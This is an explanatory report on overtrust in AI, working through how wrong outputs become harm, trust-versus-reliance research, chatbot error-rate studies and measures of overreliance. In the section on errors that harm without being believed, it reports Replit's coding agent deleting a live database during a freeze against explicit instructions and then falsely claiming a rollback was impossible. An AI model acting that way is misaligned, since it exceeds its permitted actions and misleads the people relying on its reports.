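# Overtrust in AI: how flawed systems come to cause harm

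## The argument that flawed AI is dangerous because people believe it

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) is trust that exceeds what a system's reliability warrants. Psychologists and engineers studied the problem in autopilots, ship navigation and factory control long before today's chatbots. In the debate about AI risk, it comes up through a common warning that AI is dangerous because it is unreliable, not because it is too intelligent. A recent example is *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026), a Random Lengths News opinion piece objecting that unintelligent systems now make consequential decisions in critical fields.

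The warning leaves out a step. An unreliable program that nobody consults hurts nobody. Between the wrong output and the injured patient or the emptied bank account, somebody usually has to take the output and do something with it. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. **Error.** The system produces a wrong output.
2. **Acceptance.** Someone acts on that output without catching the error.
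3. **Consequence.** Acting on that output does damage.
4. Therefore, harm follows.

Suppose a prescribing program misplaces a decimal point when calculating a child's dose, so that 5 milligrams becomes 50. The pharmacist knows the drug, sees that the dose is too high for a child of that weight, discards the prescription and calls the doctor. The error premise and the consequence premise both hold, because the program made an error and 50 milligrams would have poisoned the child, but the child is unharmed. Now suppose the program, drug and child are the same, but it is late and the program has been right all week. The pharmacist dispenses the dose shown on the screen, and the child goes to hospital.

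The same structure can be put as a product of probabilities:

P(harm) = P(error) × P(acceptance, given an error) × P(damage, given acceptance)

Making a program more accurate may not reduce harm if people then check its output less carefully. Suppose a program gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, the pharmacist misses one in ten of the wrong doses, and half of the missed ones do damage. One prescription in 20,000 then ends in harm. If the manufacturer makes the program five times as accurate, but the pharmacist is reassured and now misses half of the wrong doses, the rate of harm is 1/5,000 × 1/2 × 1/2, which is still one in 20,000. Whether people respond to better software in this way is an empirical question.

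The error premise is that the system is sometimes wrong about things that matter, so the argument can hold even if the slogan is wrong to call the system stupid. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged" because they answer expert-level science questions but still struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic mistakes in a long piece of work. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether such systems are truly intelligent, a question that an article in Random Lengths News discusses for several paragraphs. The same article describes a case that fits all three premises. A con artist told a woman that he played for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. Victims checked his story with a search engine and believed its AI answer, which wrongly confirmed the story because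 he had planted it all over the internet.

### Who states the missing premise, and how

Authors who give the warning differ in how openly they state the acceptance premise, and also in whom they imagine doing the accepting.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in Edge's *The Singularity* (2015) that the real danger is clueless machines "being ceded authority far beyond their competence". In another version, which the website Philosophy Break quotes, he said this happens because people overestimate how much their tools comprehend and so hand over authority too early.

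In his best-known line on the subject, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos said computers are a threat because "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world", not because they are too smart. His department printed the line in UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It leaves unstated the premise that people trust flawed systems. Domingos addressed trust directly three years later in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, where he told readers not to grow complacent and trust their future AI assistants "beyond their years".

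The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) makes this argument most plainly in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, which first ran in the New York Times in 2018. The danger with AI systems, she writes, is that "we will trust them too much" and let them act on their own without fully knowing their limits. She considers this a worse danger than superintelligence, which some people fear.

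In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus worries about "mediocre AI" that is unreliable, very widely used, and able to reach people and other software. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with broadly human abilities.) He hardly mentions belief, and writes that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power".

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the company's podcast that people trust ChatGPT a great deal even though it hallucinates, or generates false information. "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much," he added, according to NDTV's *Don't Trust That Much*.

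Mitchell and Altman are talking mainly about a state of mind in the people who use a system. Dennett and Marcus are talking about grants of authority and access, which a company or a ministry can make without any user believing anything. The difference has practical consequences. A psychologist can test the claim about users by showing people wrong answers and counting how many they adopt. To test the claim about authority, somebody has to look at staffing, contracts and access rights. (Part of Marcus's worry is different again: criminals who use language models on purpose, where nobody's misplaced trust in the model need come into it.)

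These statements are opinions from well-placed people, not evidence that the premise is true. Altman is the only one of the five speaking about a product he runs, and he offered an impression without any measurement. The statements do show that people who disagree about much else in AI all rely on some form of the acceptance premise.

Dennett objects only to depending on machines for more than they can do. He thinks it foolish to do large sums on paper when a calculator is faster and almost perfectly reliable, and he says that if a diagnostic system proves better than human experts, doctors will have a moral duty to use it.

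### Trust, reliance and the two ways of getting reliance wrong

Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, distinguish between trust and reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. In their research review *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a machine or another person. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output or leaving the machine in charge.

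Lee and See use a model from social psychology to connect belief to behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Conversely, a pharmacist with forty prescriptions waiting may doubt the program but dispense what it gives her anyway. The acceptance premise concerns what she does. Belief is one explanation for why she does it, but the argument often rests on the assumption that it is the only one.

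Overtrust is an attitude of trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. Overreliance is an event in which someone accepts a wrong output, and underreliance is one in which someone rejects a correct output. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, case by case.

| | The person follows the output | The person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
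| **The output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

People can over-rely on a system without overtrusting it. Suppose the prescribing program is right 99 times in 100 and the pharmacist believes exactly that, so her trust matches its reliability. If she follows every dose it recommends, she will still dispense the one that is wrong. To avoid that, she also has to be able to tell doubtful cases from safe ones. Lee and See use two terms for this: *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *functional specificity*, which is how far the trust attaches to particular functions of the system. A pharmacist with high functional specificity might trust the program's arithmetic and check its allergy warnings herself.

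"Overreliance" also has a looser meaning. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses one heading for the acceptance of AI in critical situations such as medical emergencies, emotional dependence on chatbots, and the weakening of social ties. These may all be real problems, but a person can depend emotionally on a chatbot that has never told her anything false. From here on, this report uses the word only in the narrow sense given in the table.

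Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI programs that audit software for security flaws, divides the resulting errors into the usual two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's incorrect advice, as the pharmacist does when she dispenses 50 milligrams. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. For example, the pharmacist's program might normally warn of dangerous drug combinations but miss one. If she is used to its warnings and does not check for herself, the patient takes both drugs.

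The premise that people believe AI must also cover omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the AI didn't mention it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes AI models that, once given a specific task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. The paper predicts accidents when users overtrust a model that leaves out such signals. It measured only the models' omissions and relies on older research into automation bias, including a review of studies with clinicians, for its claims about users. More direct evidence about people who work with today's systems is growing; Bengio and colleagues report that findings of automation bias in tasks done with generative AI accumulated over the year before their report.

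### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of this vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 sorted the ways people interact with automation into four categories.

*Use* means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Trust, mental workload and risk all affect use, but Parasuraman and Riley thought it was hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ greatly.

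*Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Workload matters here too, as do the reliability and consistency of the automation and how visibly it displays its own state. Lee and See give two cases. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. (Writers on AI safety often use "misuse" for deliberate wrongdoing with AI. Parasuraman and Riley mean nothing of the kind: their misusers have good intentions.)

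*Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation, and it is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 contains a dangerous combination of drugs, and the program catches every one but also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the harmless prescriptions. The pharmacist will see about fifty false alarms for every true one, and she will probably stop reading them carefully. Disuse also occurs without alarms. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefit of installing them.

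*Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's job then consists of whatever tasks were not automated. For example, a hospital might buy a prescribing program, halve the number of pharmacists and tell the rest to "check" the program's output. According to Parasuraman and Riley, abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

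This last category is the most useful of the four for the argument about flawed AI because it connects the two groups of authors. Mitchell describes users who trust too much, and Dennett describes institutions that cede too much authority. These explanations can be compatible, since an institution's decision can create the conditions in which users stop checking. That decision also makes it harder to say whether the wrong dose was accepted by the pharmacist who had twenty seconds to look at it or the manager who set that limit.

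### What the premise leaves open

The acceptance premise seems necessary in the pharmacist's case only because a pharmacist stands between the program and the patient. Software that controls an infusion pump directly can cause harm without anyone believing its output when it goes wrong. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* (2026) says that an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can be enough for major harm, a description that doesn't depend on the user's belief. Someone did decide to grant that access, though, and whether that decision counts as acceptance affects how much of the argument depends on trust.

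The argument depends on how often people accept AI's wrong outputs. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) refers to a "human baseline overtrust in AI", which suggests that people normally trust AI too much. The paper mills are a reminder that people also trust it too little. Nobody accepts or catches every wrong output, and there is no reason to expect a radiologist, a student and a customer asking about a refund to accept them at the same rate.

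It also matters whether people can learn, or be helped, to accept fewer wrong outputs. If training, working conditions or screen design can lower the rate of acceptance far enough, people can live with a fairly unreliable system, as they live with unreliable colleagues. If these measures barely lower the rate, the remaining options are to make the systems more accurate or to keep them away from decisions where an error does serious damage.

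## From a wrong answer to a harm, step by step

The formula for the pharmacist's program gave the chance that a single prescription ends in harm. To estimate the harm a system does across everyone who uses it, one also needs to know how often people use it and how much they lose each time a wrong answer gets through:

Expected harm = number of uses × error rate × wrong-advice acceptance rate × average loss

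Price, convenience and default settings all affect how often people use an AI system. Google puts its AI Overviews, short AI-written summaries, above the ordinary search results, and users cannot opt out of them, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). As a result, many people use the system without choosing to.

The error rate depends on the model and the questions people ask, so one product can have a low rate on questions about capital cities and a high one on questions about this morning's news.

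The wrong-advice acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that people adopt after seeing them. It should be lower for people who know the subject and have time to check. Futurism reports on an experiment that Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania ran with 359 participants. Those who consulted ChatGPT followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong.

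The average loss depends on what the answer is for and whether anyone can undo the mistake. A wrong answer in a pub quiz loses a point. If a company's database is deleted, the company may lose its records, or only an afternoon if it has a good backup.

### An invented example

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. Its users accept half of the wrong answers, so 5 take effect. The manufacturer then cuts the error rate to 2 per cent. Users check less because they rarely see a mistake, so they accept 90 per cent of the wrong answers, and 1.8 take effect per 100 questions. If the system's improved reputation then leads people to ask it ten times as many questions, 18 wrong answers take effect.

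| | Uses | Wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Improved system | 100 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Improved system, ten times the use | 1,000 | 20 | 18 |

If the average loss stays the same, harm per use has fallen by almost two-thirds while total harm has more than tripled. A company could accurately report the first figure and a critic the second. But the formula counts only losses, and the more heavily used system also gives 980 correct answers, compared with 90 from the old one. Whether those extra correct answers are worth 18 mishaps depends on what people would have done without the system.

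Carelessness can cancel out better accuracy only up to a point, because users can't accept more than 100 per cent of wrong answers. Harm per use must fall once the new error rate is below the old error rate times the old acceptance rate, which in the example is 10 per cent × 50 per cent, or 5 per cent. At a 6 per cent error rate, users who accept 90 per cent of wrong answers would be slightly worse off than before, with 5.4 mishaps per 100 uses instead of 5. At 4 per cent, they would be better off even if they accepted every wrong answer. This assumes that they don't start bringing the system higher-stakes questions, which would raise the average loss. With ten times the use, the error rate would have to fall below 0.5 per cent to guarantee a drop in total harm.

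The threshold depends on how well people checked to begin with. The pharmacist missed only one wrong dose in ten, so her program's error rate would have to fall by more than 90 per cent before patients were certain to benefit. If users already accept about 80 per cent of wrong answers, as in Shaw and Nave's experiment, cutting the error rate by more than a fifth is enough. Stein also worries, in the essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, that laxer checking will cancel out better accuracy. This risk is greatest for careful professionals, because they have more checking to give up than casual users.

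### What the 45 per cent counts

Putting a real error rate into the formula is harder than it looks. Futurism wrote that even the most advanced chatbots "gave wrong answers a whopping 45 percent of the time", and Gizmodo ran a headline to the same effect. The figure comes from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), and it counts something broader than wrong answers. (The EBU, or European Broadcasting Union, is an alliance of public broadcasters.)

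Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialising (adding a point of view that the source did not contain). The 45 per cent figure is the share of answers with at least one "significant issue" on any of these five criteria. It would include an answer that got every fact right but didn't link to a source.

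Sourcing was the most common failure, with significant issues in 31 per cent of answers. Significant accuracy issues appeared in 20 per cent. This is the study's closest measure of how often answers were wrong, because journalists used the rating only for inaccuracies that could materially mislead a reader. The 20 per cent includes faulty quotations. Without them, the counts in the study's appendix add up to 464 answers, or 17 per cent.

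The choice of figure even changes which assistant looks worst. Gemini had a significant issue of any kind in 76 per cent of its answers, twice the rate of any rival, because 72 per cent had a serious sourcing problem. But it had the fewest serious failures of factual accuracy, leaving aside quotations, at 14 per cent against ChatGPT's 20. The EBU added to the confusion with its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), which put the 45 per cent in the headline as how often assistants "misrepresent" the news.

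Bad sourcing still affects the formula, mainly through acceptance, because a reader who follows a link and finds nothing relevant has one less way to catch the error.

These were also not the most advanced chatbots. At the time, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and the free version of Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The assistants were already improving. When the EBU and BBC compared the BBC's own ratings with its ratings from half a year earlier, the share of answers with any significant issue had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent, and the share with a significant accuracy issue from 31 to 25 per cent.

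### Error rates in 2026

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 95.6 per cent correct, or one error in about 22 questions. GPT-5 got 85 per cent, or one error in about seven, and the older GPT-4o mini got 69 per cent.

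People seldom give a chatbot five answers to choose from. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options on another day in April, average accuracy fell from 86.9 per cent to about 71 per cent. Their questions asked for exact details such as a date or a sum of money, while the journalists in the EBU and BBC study assessed whether an answer would mislead a reader, so comparing the two results doesn't show that chatbots had become worse.

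Accuracy dropped much further when the question contained a mistake. The researchers took a set of questions and changed one detail in each, for example by crediting a statistic to the wrong organisation. GPT-5 then got 19 per cent right and Grok 4, the best of the four models in this test, got 70 per cent. Suzgun and colleagues treat the test as a probe of the models' limits and caution against reading the results as everyday performance. In August 2026 NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard ran a more realistic test, with 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time.

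On some narrow tasks, the newest models make almost no mistakes. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted critical mistakes in answers about stroke care. All but one of the models tested in October 2025 made between one and three. In June 2026, several models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, made none. Other error rates have barely changed. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models refer to software packages that don't exist when writing code. Five recent models did so in 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of package mentions, and the best of them only matched the best model of 2024.

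Google's AI Overviews show how heavy use turns an error rate into a very large number of wrong answers. The start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches for the New York Times, whose article appears in The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi found 15 per cent of the summaries wrong in October 2025 and 9 per cent wrong in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer model. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If every search brought up a summary, a 9 per cent error rate would mean about 50 million wrong answers an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gives 225 billion wrong answers a year from the same analysis. That is half of 9 per cent of 5 trillion, which would fit if about half of all searches brought up a summary.

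These totals deserve some caution because Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a standard test of factual knowledge that Google says contains errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The totals also cover only the first two factors in the formula. For example, The Star reported that Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the summary replied that there were no credible reports of his death. That answer counts as an error, but it apparently caused no harm because Punwasi saw a newspaper headline about the death just below it.

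The threshold from the invented example applies here too. Since 9 is 60 per cent of 15, the February upgrade must have reduced harm per search if people had been accepting more than 60 per cent of the wrong summaries. Shaw and Nave's figure of 79.8 per cent is above that threshold, but they tested a different product on different questions. The upgrade also made answers harder to check. The share of correct summaries that linked to pages that did not fully support them rose from 37 per cent in October to 56 per cent in February.

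### Errors that do harm without being believed

The wrong-advice acceptance rate covers only cases where a person sees a wrong answer and decides what to do with it, which leaves out many harms.

Sometimes the people affected did not choose to use the system. Stein describes a hiring manager who has an AI system summarise and rank hundreds of applications. If the system overlooks an unusual career path, the applicant loses an interview without ever having seen the ranking. An example from the EBU and BBC concerns Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction a court quashed after 38 years. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began earlier, while the appeal was under way. The journalist who reviewed the answer called it materially unfair to the police. In both cases,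 the hiring manager or a reader still has to believe the output before it does much damage.

Belief matters less when staff have to follow the system. Suppose an insurer requires its claims handlers to pay whatever figure the software produces and disciplines those who depart from it too often. A handler sees that the software has valued a £4,000 roof repair at £400, but she offers the customer £400 anyway. She already knows the figure is wrong, so there is no false belief to correct. Her manager may overtrust the software, or may know exactly how often it is wrong and like it because it is cheap.

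Software can also act before anyone reviews what it is about to do. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software for a user, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr. Lemkin had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025), but it deleted the database without showing him the change first. Tom's Hardware reports that the deletion happened during a freeze meant to prevent this kind of damage.

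After wiping the database in an action that nobody had reviewed, the agent made a more familiar kind of error by telling Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the database, was impossible. This was false, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces, and he recovered the data.

When an agent acts without review, the acceptance rate is in effect 100 per cent, whatever its user thinks of it. Replit's remedies addressed other steps in the chain. Fortune (2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate live databases from those used in development. He also announced improvements to the rollback system. Both measures limit what an error can destroy. A new "planning-only" mode lets users work with the agent without putting the live system at risk.

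In other cases, someone could check the answers but nobody pays for it. Suppose a firm knows that one in 50 of its chatbot's answers is wrong. Each wrong answer costs the firm £100 in refunds, and checking an answer costs £4 in staff time. The firm would have to spend £200 on 50 checks to catch one error, so it saves money by checking nothing. If each error also costs the customer £1,000, checking would save money overall, but the customer doesn't decide what the firm spends on it. Checking is slow even for professionals. The EBU and BBC needed 271 journalists to rate about 3,000 answers.

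### The premise that survives

Sometimes the person who trusted the system too much is further up the chain, such as the manager who made the rule or whoever gave the agent access to a live database. A defender of the overtrust argument could reply that there is always such a person. One test is to ask what would change if everyone involved learned how often the system is wrong. The hiring manager might go back to reading applications. Lemkin might have kept the agent away from live data, and Replit might have separated the databases sooner. Overtrust plausibly explains part of those cases. But the claims handler would still send the £400 letter, and the firm already knows its chatbot's error rate.

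The argument must therefore rest on unchecked reliance, a broader premise than overtrust. Reliance is unchecked when a wrong output takes effect, through a person or a machine, before anyone catches the error. Overtrust is one cause. Others are orders from an employer, the lack of a reviewer, and the effort or expense of checking. Stein adds that many users couldn't judge the answer even if they tried, because they don't know what a good one looks like. The third factor in the formula then becomes the share of wrong outputs that take effect unchecked. The wrong-advice acceptance rate measures that share only where a person sees the answer and is free to reject it.

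## How overreliance is measured

The wrong-advice acceptance rate counts everyone who adopts a wrong answer from the AI, including people who would have given the same answer without it. To tell who was misled, researchers need to know what each person would have answered alone. Several common measures don't account for this.

### Trust scores and agreement rates

The cheapest method is a questionnaire in which people rate how much they trust a system, but their answers only weakly predict what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much participants said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire scores accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Trust and reliance can even move in opposite directions. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper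 and Gadiraju, 2023) cites an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which people who considered themselves very familiar with a task trusted an assistant more but relied on it less.

Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would not show whether the advice people followed was right. The agreement rate, the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's, doesn't show this either. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Anna accepts the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Ben accepts 60 of the right answers, rejects the other 20, and accepts all 20 wrong ones. Both agree with the AI on 80 questions, but Anna gets all 100 right and Ben gets 60 right.

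Final accuracy distinguishes Anna from Ben, but it doesn't show what kind of mistake a person makes. Someone who follows this AI every time will score 80, and so will someone who catches all 20 of its errors but rejects 20 of its right answers.

### Asking for a first answer

Experimenters present AI advice in two main ways. In a concurrent protocol, the person sees the question and the AI's answer together and gives one answer. In a sequential protocol, the person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call the sequential arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the human as judge.

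In a sequential experiment, He and colleagues gave 249 people logic questions with four possible answers. Participants first answered each question without help. They then saw the question again with the AI's choice beside their own, and could keep or change their answer.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, explain that unless participants give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can't separate the effect of the advice from what would have happened anyway. Most researchers who measure appropriate reliance now ask for a first answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a sequential protocol, in which participants answer before and after seeing the advice. Four used a concurrent protocol, in which participants see the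 advice from the start, and some experiments used both.

The sequential protocol may underestimate overreliance, because people who ask a chatbot a question don't usually write down their own answer first, and doing so may make them think harder about the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested asking for a first answer as one of three techniques for reducing overreliance, so an experiment that asks for one may report a lower rate than the same people would show in ordinary use. The evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and they were about equally accurate whether they saw the AI's prediction at once or only after making their own. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) question that comparison in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, because in their reanalysis the best score that participants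 could have reached differed between the two groups.

### Eight possible outcomes

A person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Researchers have named these combinations in three competing ways.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
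| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | – | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
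| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | – | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view leaves out the first column, so it counts the top row as overreliance even though the advice only repeated a mistake the person had already made.

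The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. They look only at the four rows in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at the start, because only there does the choice between them decide the result. From these rows they derive two measures:

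- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. A person has to judge the advice case by case to score well on both.

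In 2023, Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance view, which classifies reliance by whether the technology's influence on the final decision was good or bad. Its category names can mislead, because "beneficial overreliance" includes cases where a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one, even though the person has not accepted a wrong answer.

A single score can hide where an improvement came from, so it matters to keep the two measures apart. Casolin and colleagues report that in Schemmer's experiment, explanations of the AI's advice led people to accept more good advice (RAIR) but made no significant difference to how well they resisted bad advice (RSR). Similarly, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode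 it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman has to decide whether each of 100 hotel reviews is genuine or fake. She first judges each review on her own, then sees an AI's verdict and makes her final decision. When she and the AI agree, she keeps her answer.

| | Cases | What she does | Right in the end |
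|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Both wrong | 8 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
| Only she is right | 12 | Holds firm in 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **77** |

Her RAIR is 24/30, or 0.80, and her RSR is 3/12, or 0.25. She would have scored 62 alone (the 50 plus the 12). The AI would have scored 80 alone, and together they scored 77.

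She over-relies on the AI, because she gives up nine of the 12 right answers that it disputes. She still does much better with it, because it helps her correct 24 mistakes and leads her into nine, a net gain of 15. A low RSR therefore doesn't prove that people would do better without the system, but it does show how much more they could gain. If she kept nine of the 12 right answers, her RSR would rise to 0.75, and the pair would score 83 and beat the AI alone.

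The example also shows how much a reported rate depends on which cases researchers count. The AI was wrong in 20 cases and she ended up with its answer in 17, so her wrong-advice acceptance rate is 85 per cent. This includes eight reviews she would have misjudged anyway. If researchers count only the cases where she was right at first, the rate is nine in 12, or 75 per cent. Raees and Papangelis list an overreliance formula that divides the same nine cases by all 42 initial disagreements, which gives 21 per cent. Shaw and Nave's figure of 79.8 per cent for ChatGPT users should be compared with the 85 per cent, because it counts all the wrong advice that people followed, whatever they would have answered alone.

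Cabitza and colleagues use odds instead of shares. Their measure of automation bias divides the odds that she abandons a right answer in a given case (9 to 91) by the odds that she defends one (3 to 97). The result is about 3.2, and anything above 1 indicates harmful influence. Their companion measure compares her six refusals of right advice with her 24 corrections in the same way. The result is 0.2, and anything below 1 indicates helpful influence. By these measures, the AI's influence on her is harmful in disagreements where her first answer was right and helpful in those where it was wrong.

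### When the answer is a number

RAIR and RSR suit questions with a right and a wrong answer. For estimates, such as a price or a probability, researchers can use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a buyer values a house at £200,000, an AI values it at £300,000, and the buyer settles on £250,000. The weight of advice is 50,000/100,000, or 0.5. A buyer who ignored the AI would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down.)

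The measure shows how much the advice influenced someone, but not whether it helped. If the house is worth £210,000, the buyer moved too far from the first estimate, and if it is worth £290,000, the buyer didn't move far enough, but the weight is 0.5 in both cases. The weight is also undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero.

### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

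Guo and colleagues point out that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictory conclusions. In the hotel example, the woman and the AI together score 77, while the AI alone scores 80, which suggests that she should follow the AI more. But she loses nine answers by accepting wrong advice and only six by rejecting right advice, which suggests that she should follow it less.

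Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. The woman followed the AI in 33 of 42 disagreements (24 rightly and nine wrongly), so her level is 0.79.

They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker that sees the same case and the same two answers and makes the best possible use of them. If we assume for simplicity that it always picks the right answer when there is one, it follows the AI in 30 of the 42 disagreements and scores 92. If it had to follow the AI 33 times, as the woman did, it would accept the 30 right answers and three wrong ones, and score 89.

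The gap between 92 and 89 is the *reliance loss*, the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom. The gap between 89 and the woman's 77 is the *discrimination loss*, the cost of following it in the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that the ideal judge could add to the better of human and AI alone. Here that is also 12 points, so the losses become 0.25 and 1.)

Twelve of her 15 lost points therefore come from poor discrimination. When she and the AI disagree, she accepts its answer 80 per cent of the time when it is right and 75 per cent of the time when it is wrong, so she can hardly tell the two apart. Warning her to trust the AI a little less would address only the three points of reliance loss. To recover the other 12, she would need some way to recognise a doubtful verdict. Lee and See call this ability resolution.

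Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed it too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Their performance suffered far more because they followed it on the wrong questions.

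In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI. The AI was so much better at the task that even an ideal judge would have gained little by combining the people's judgments with the AI's. A study like that can't show much about how well people and AI complement each other.

These results depend on how researchers estimate the ideal judge's performance. Guo and colleagues mostly estimated it from the same data they were scoring, so the ideal judge had the benefit of hindsight and set a standard that no participant could reach. They also tried a more cautious estimate and report that it supported their conclusions.

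Their framework is also useful for studying harm because it measures lost payoff instead of counting mistakes. If the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right, the loss is small whichever one the person follows. Accepting even one recommendation can cause a large loss when the AI is likely to be wrong and the stakes are high.

### What the experiments have covered

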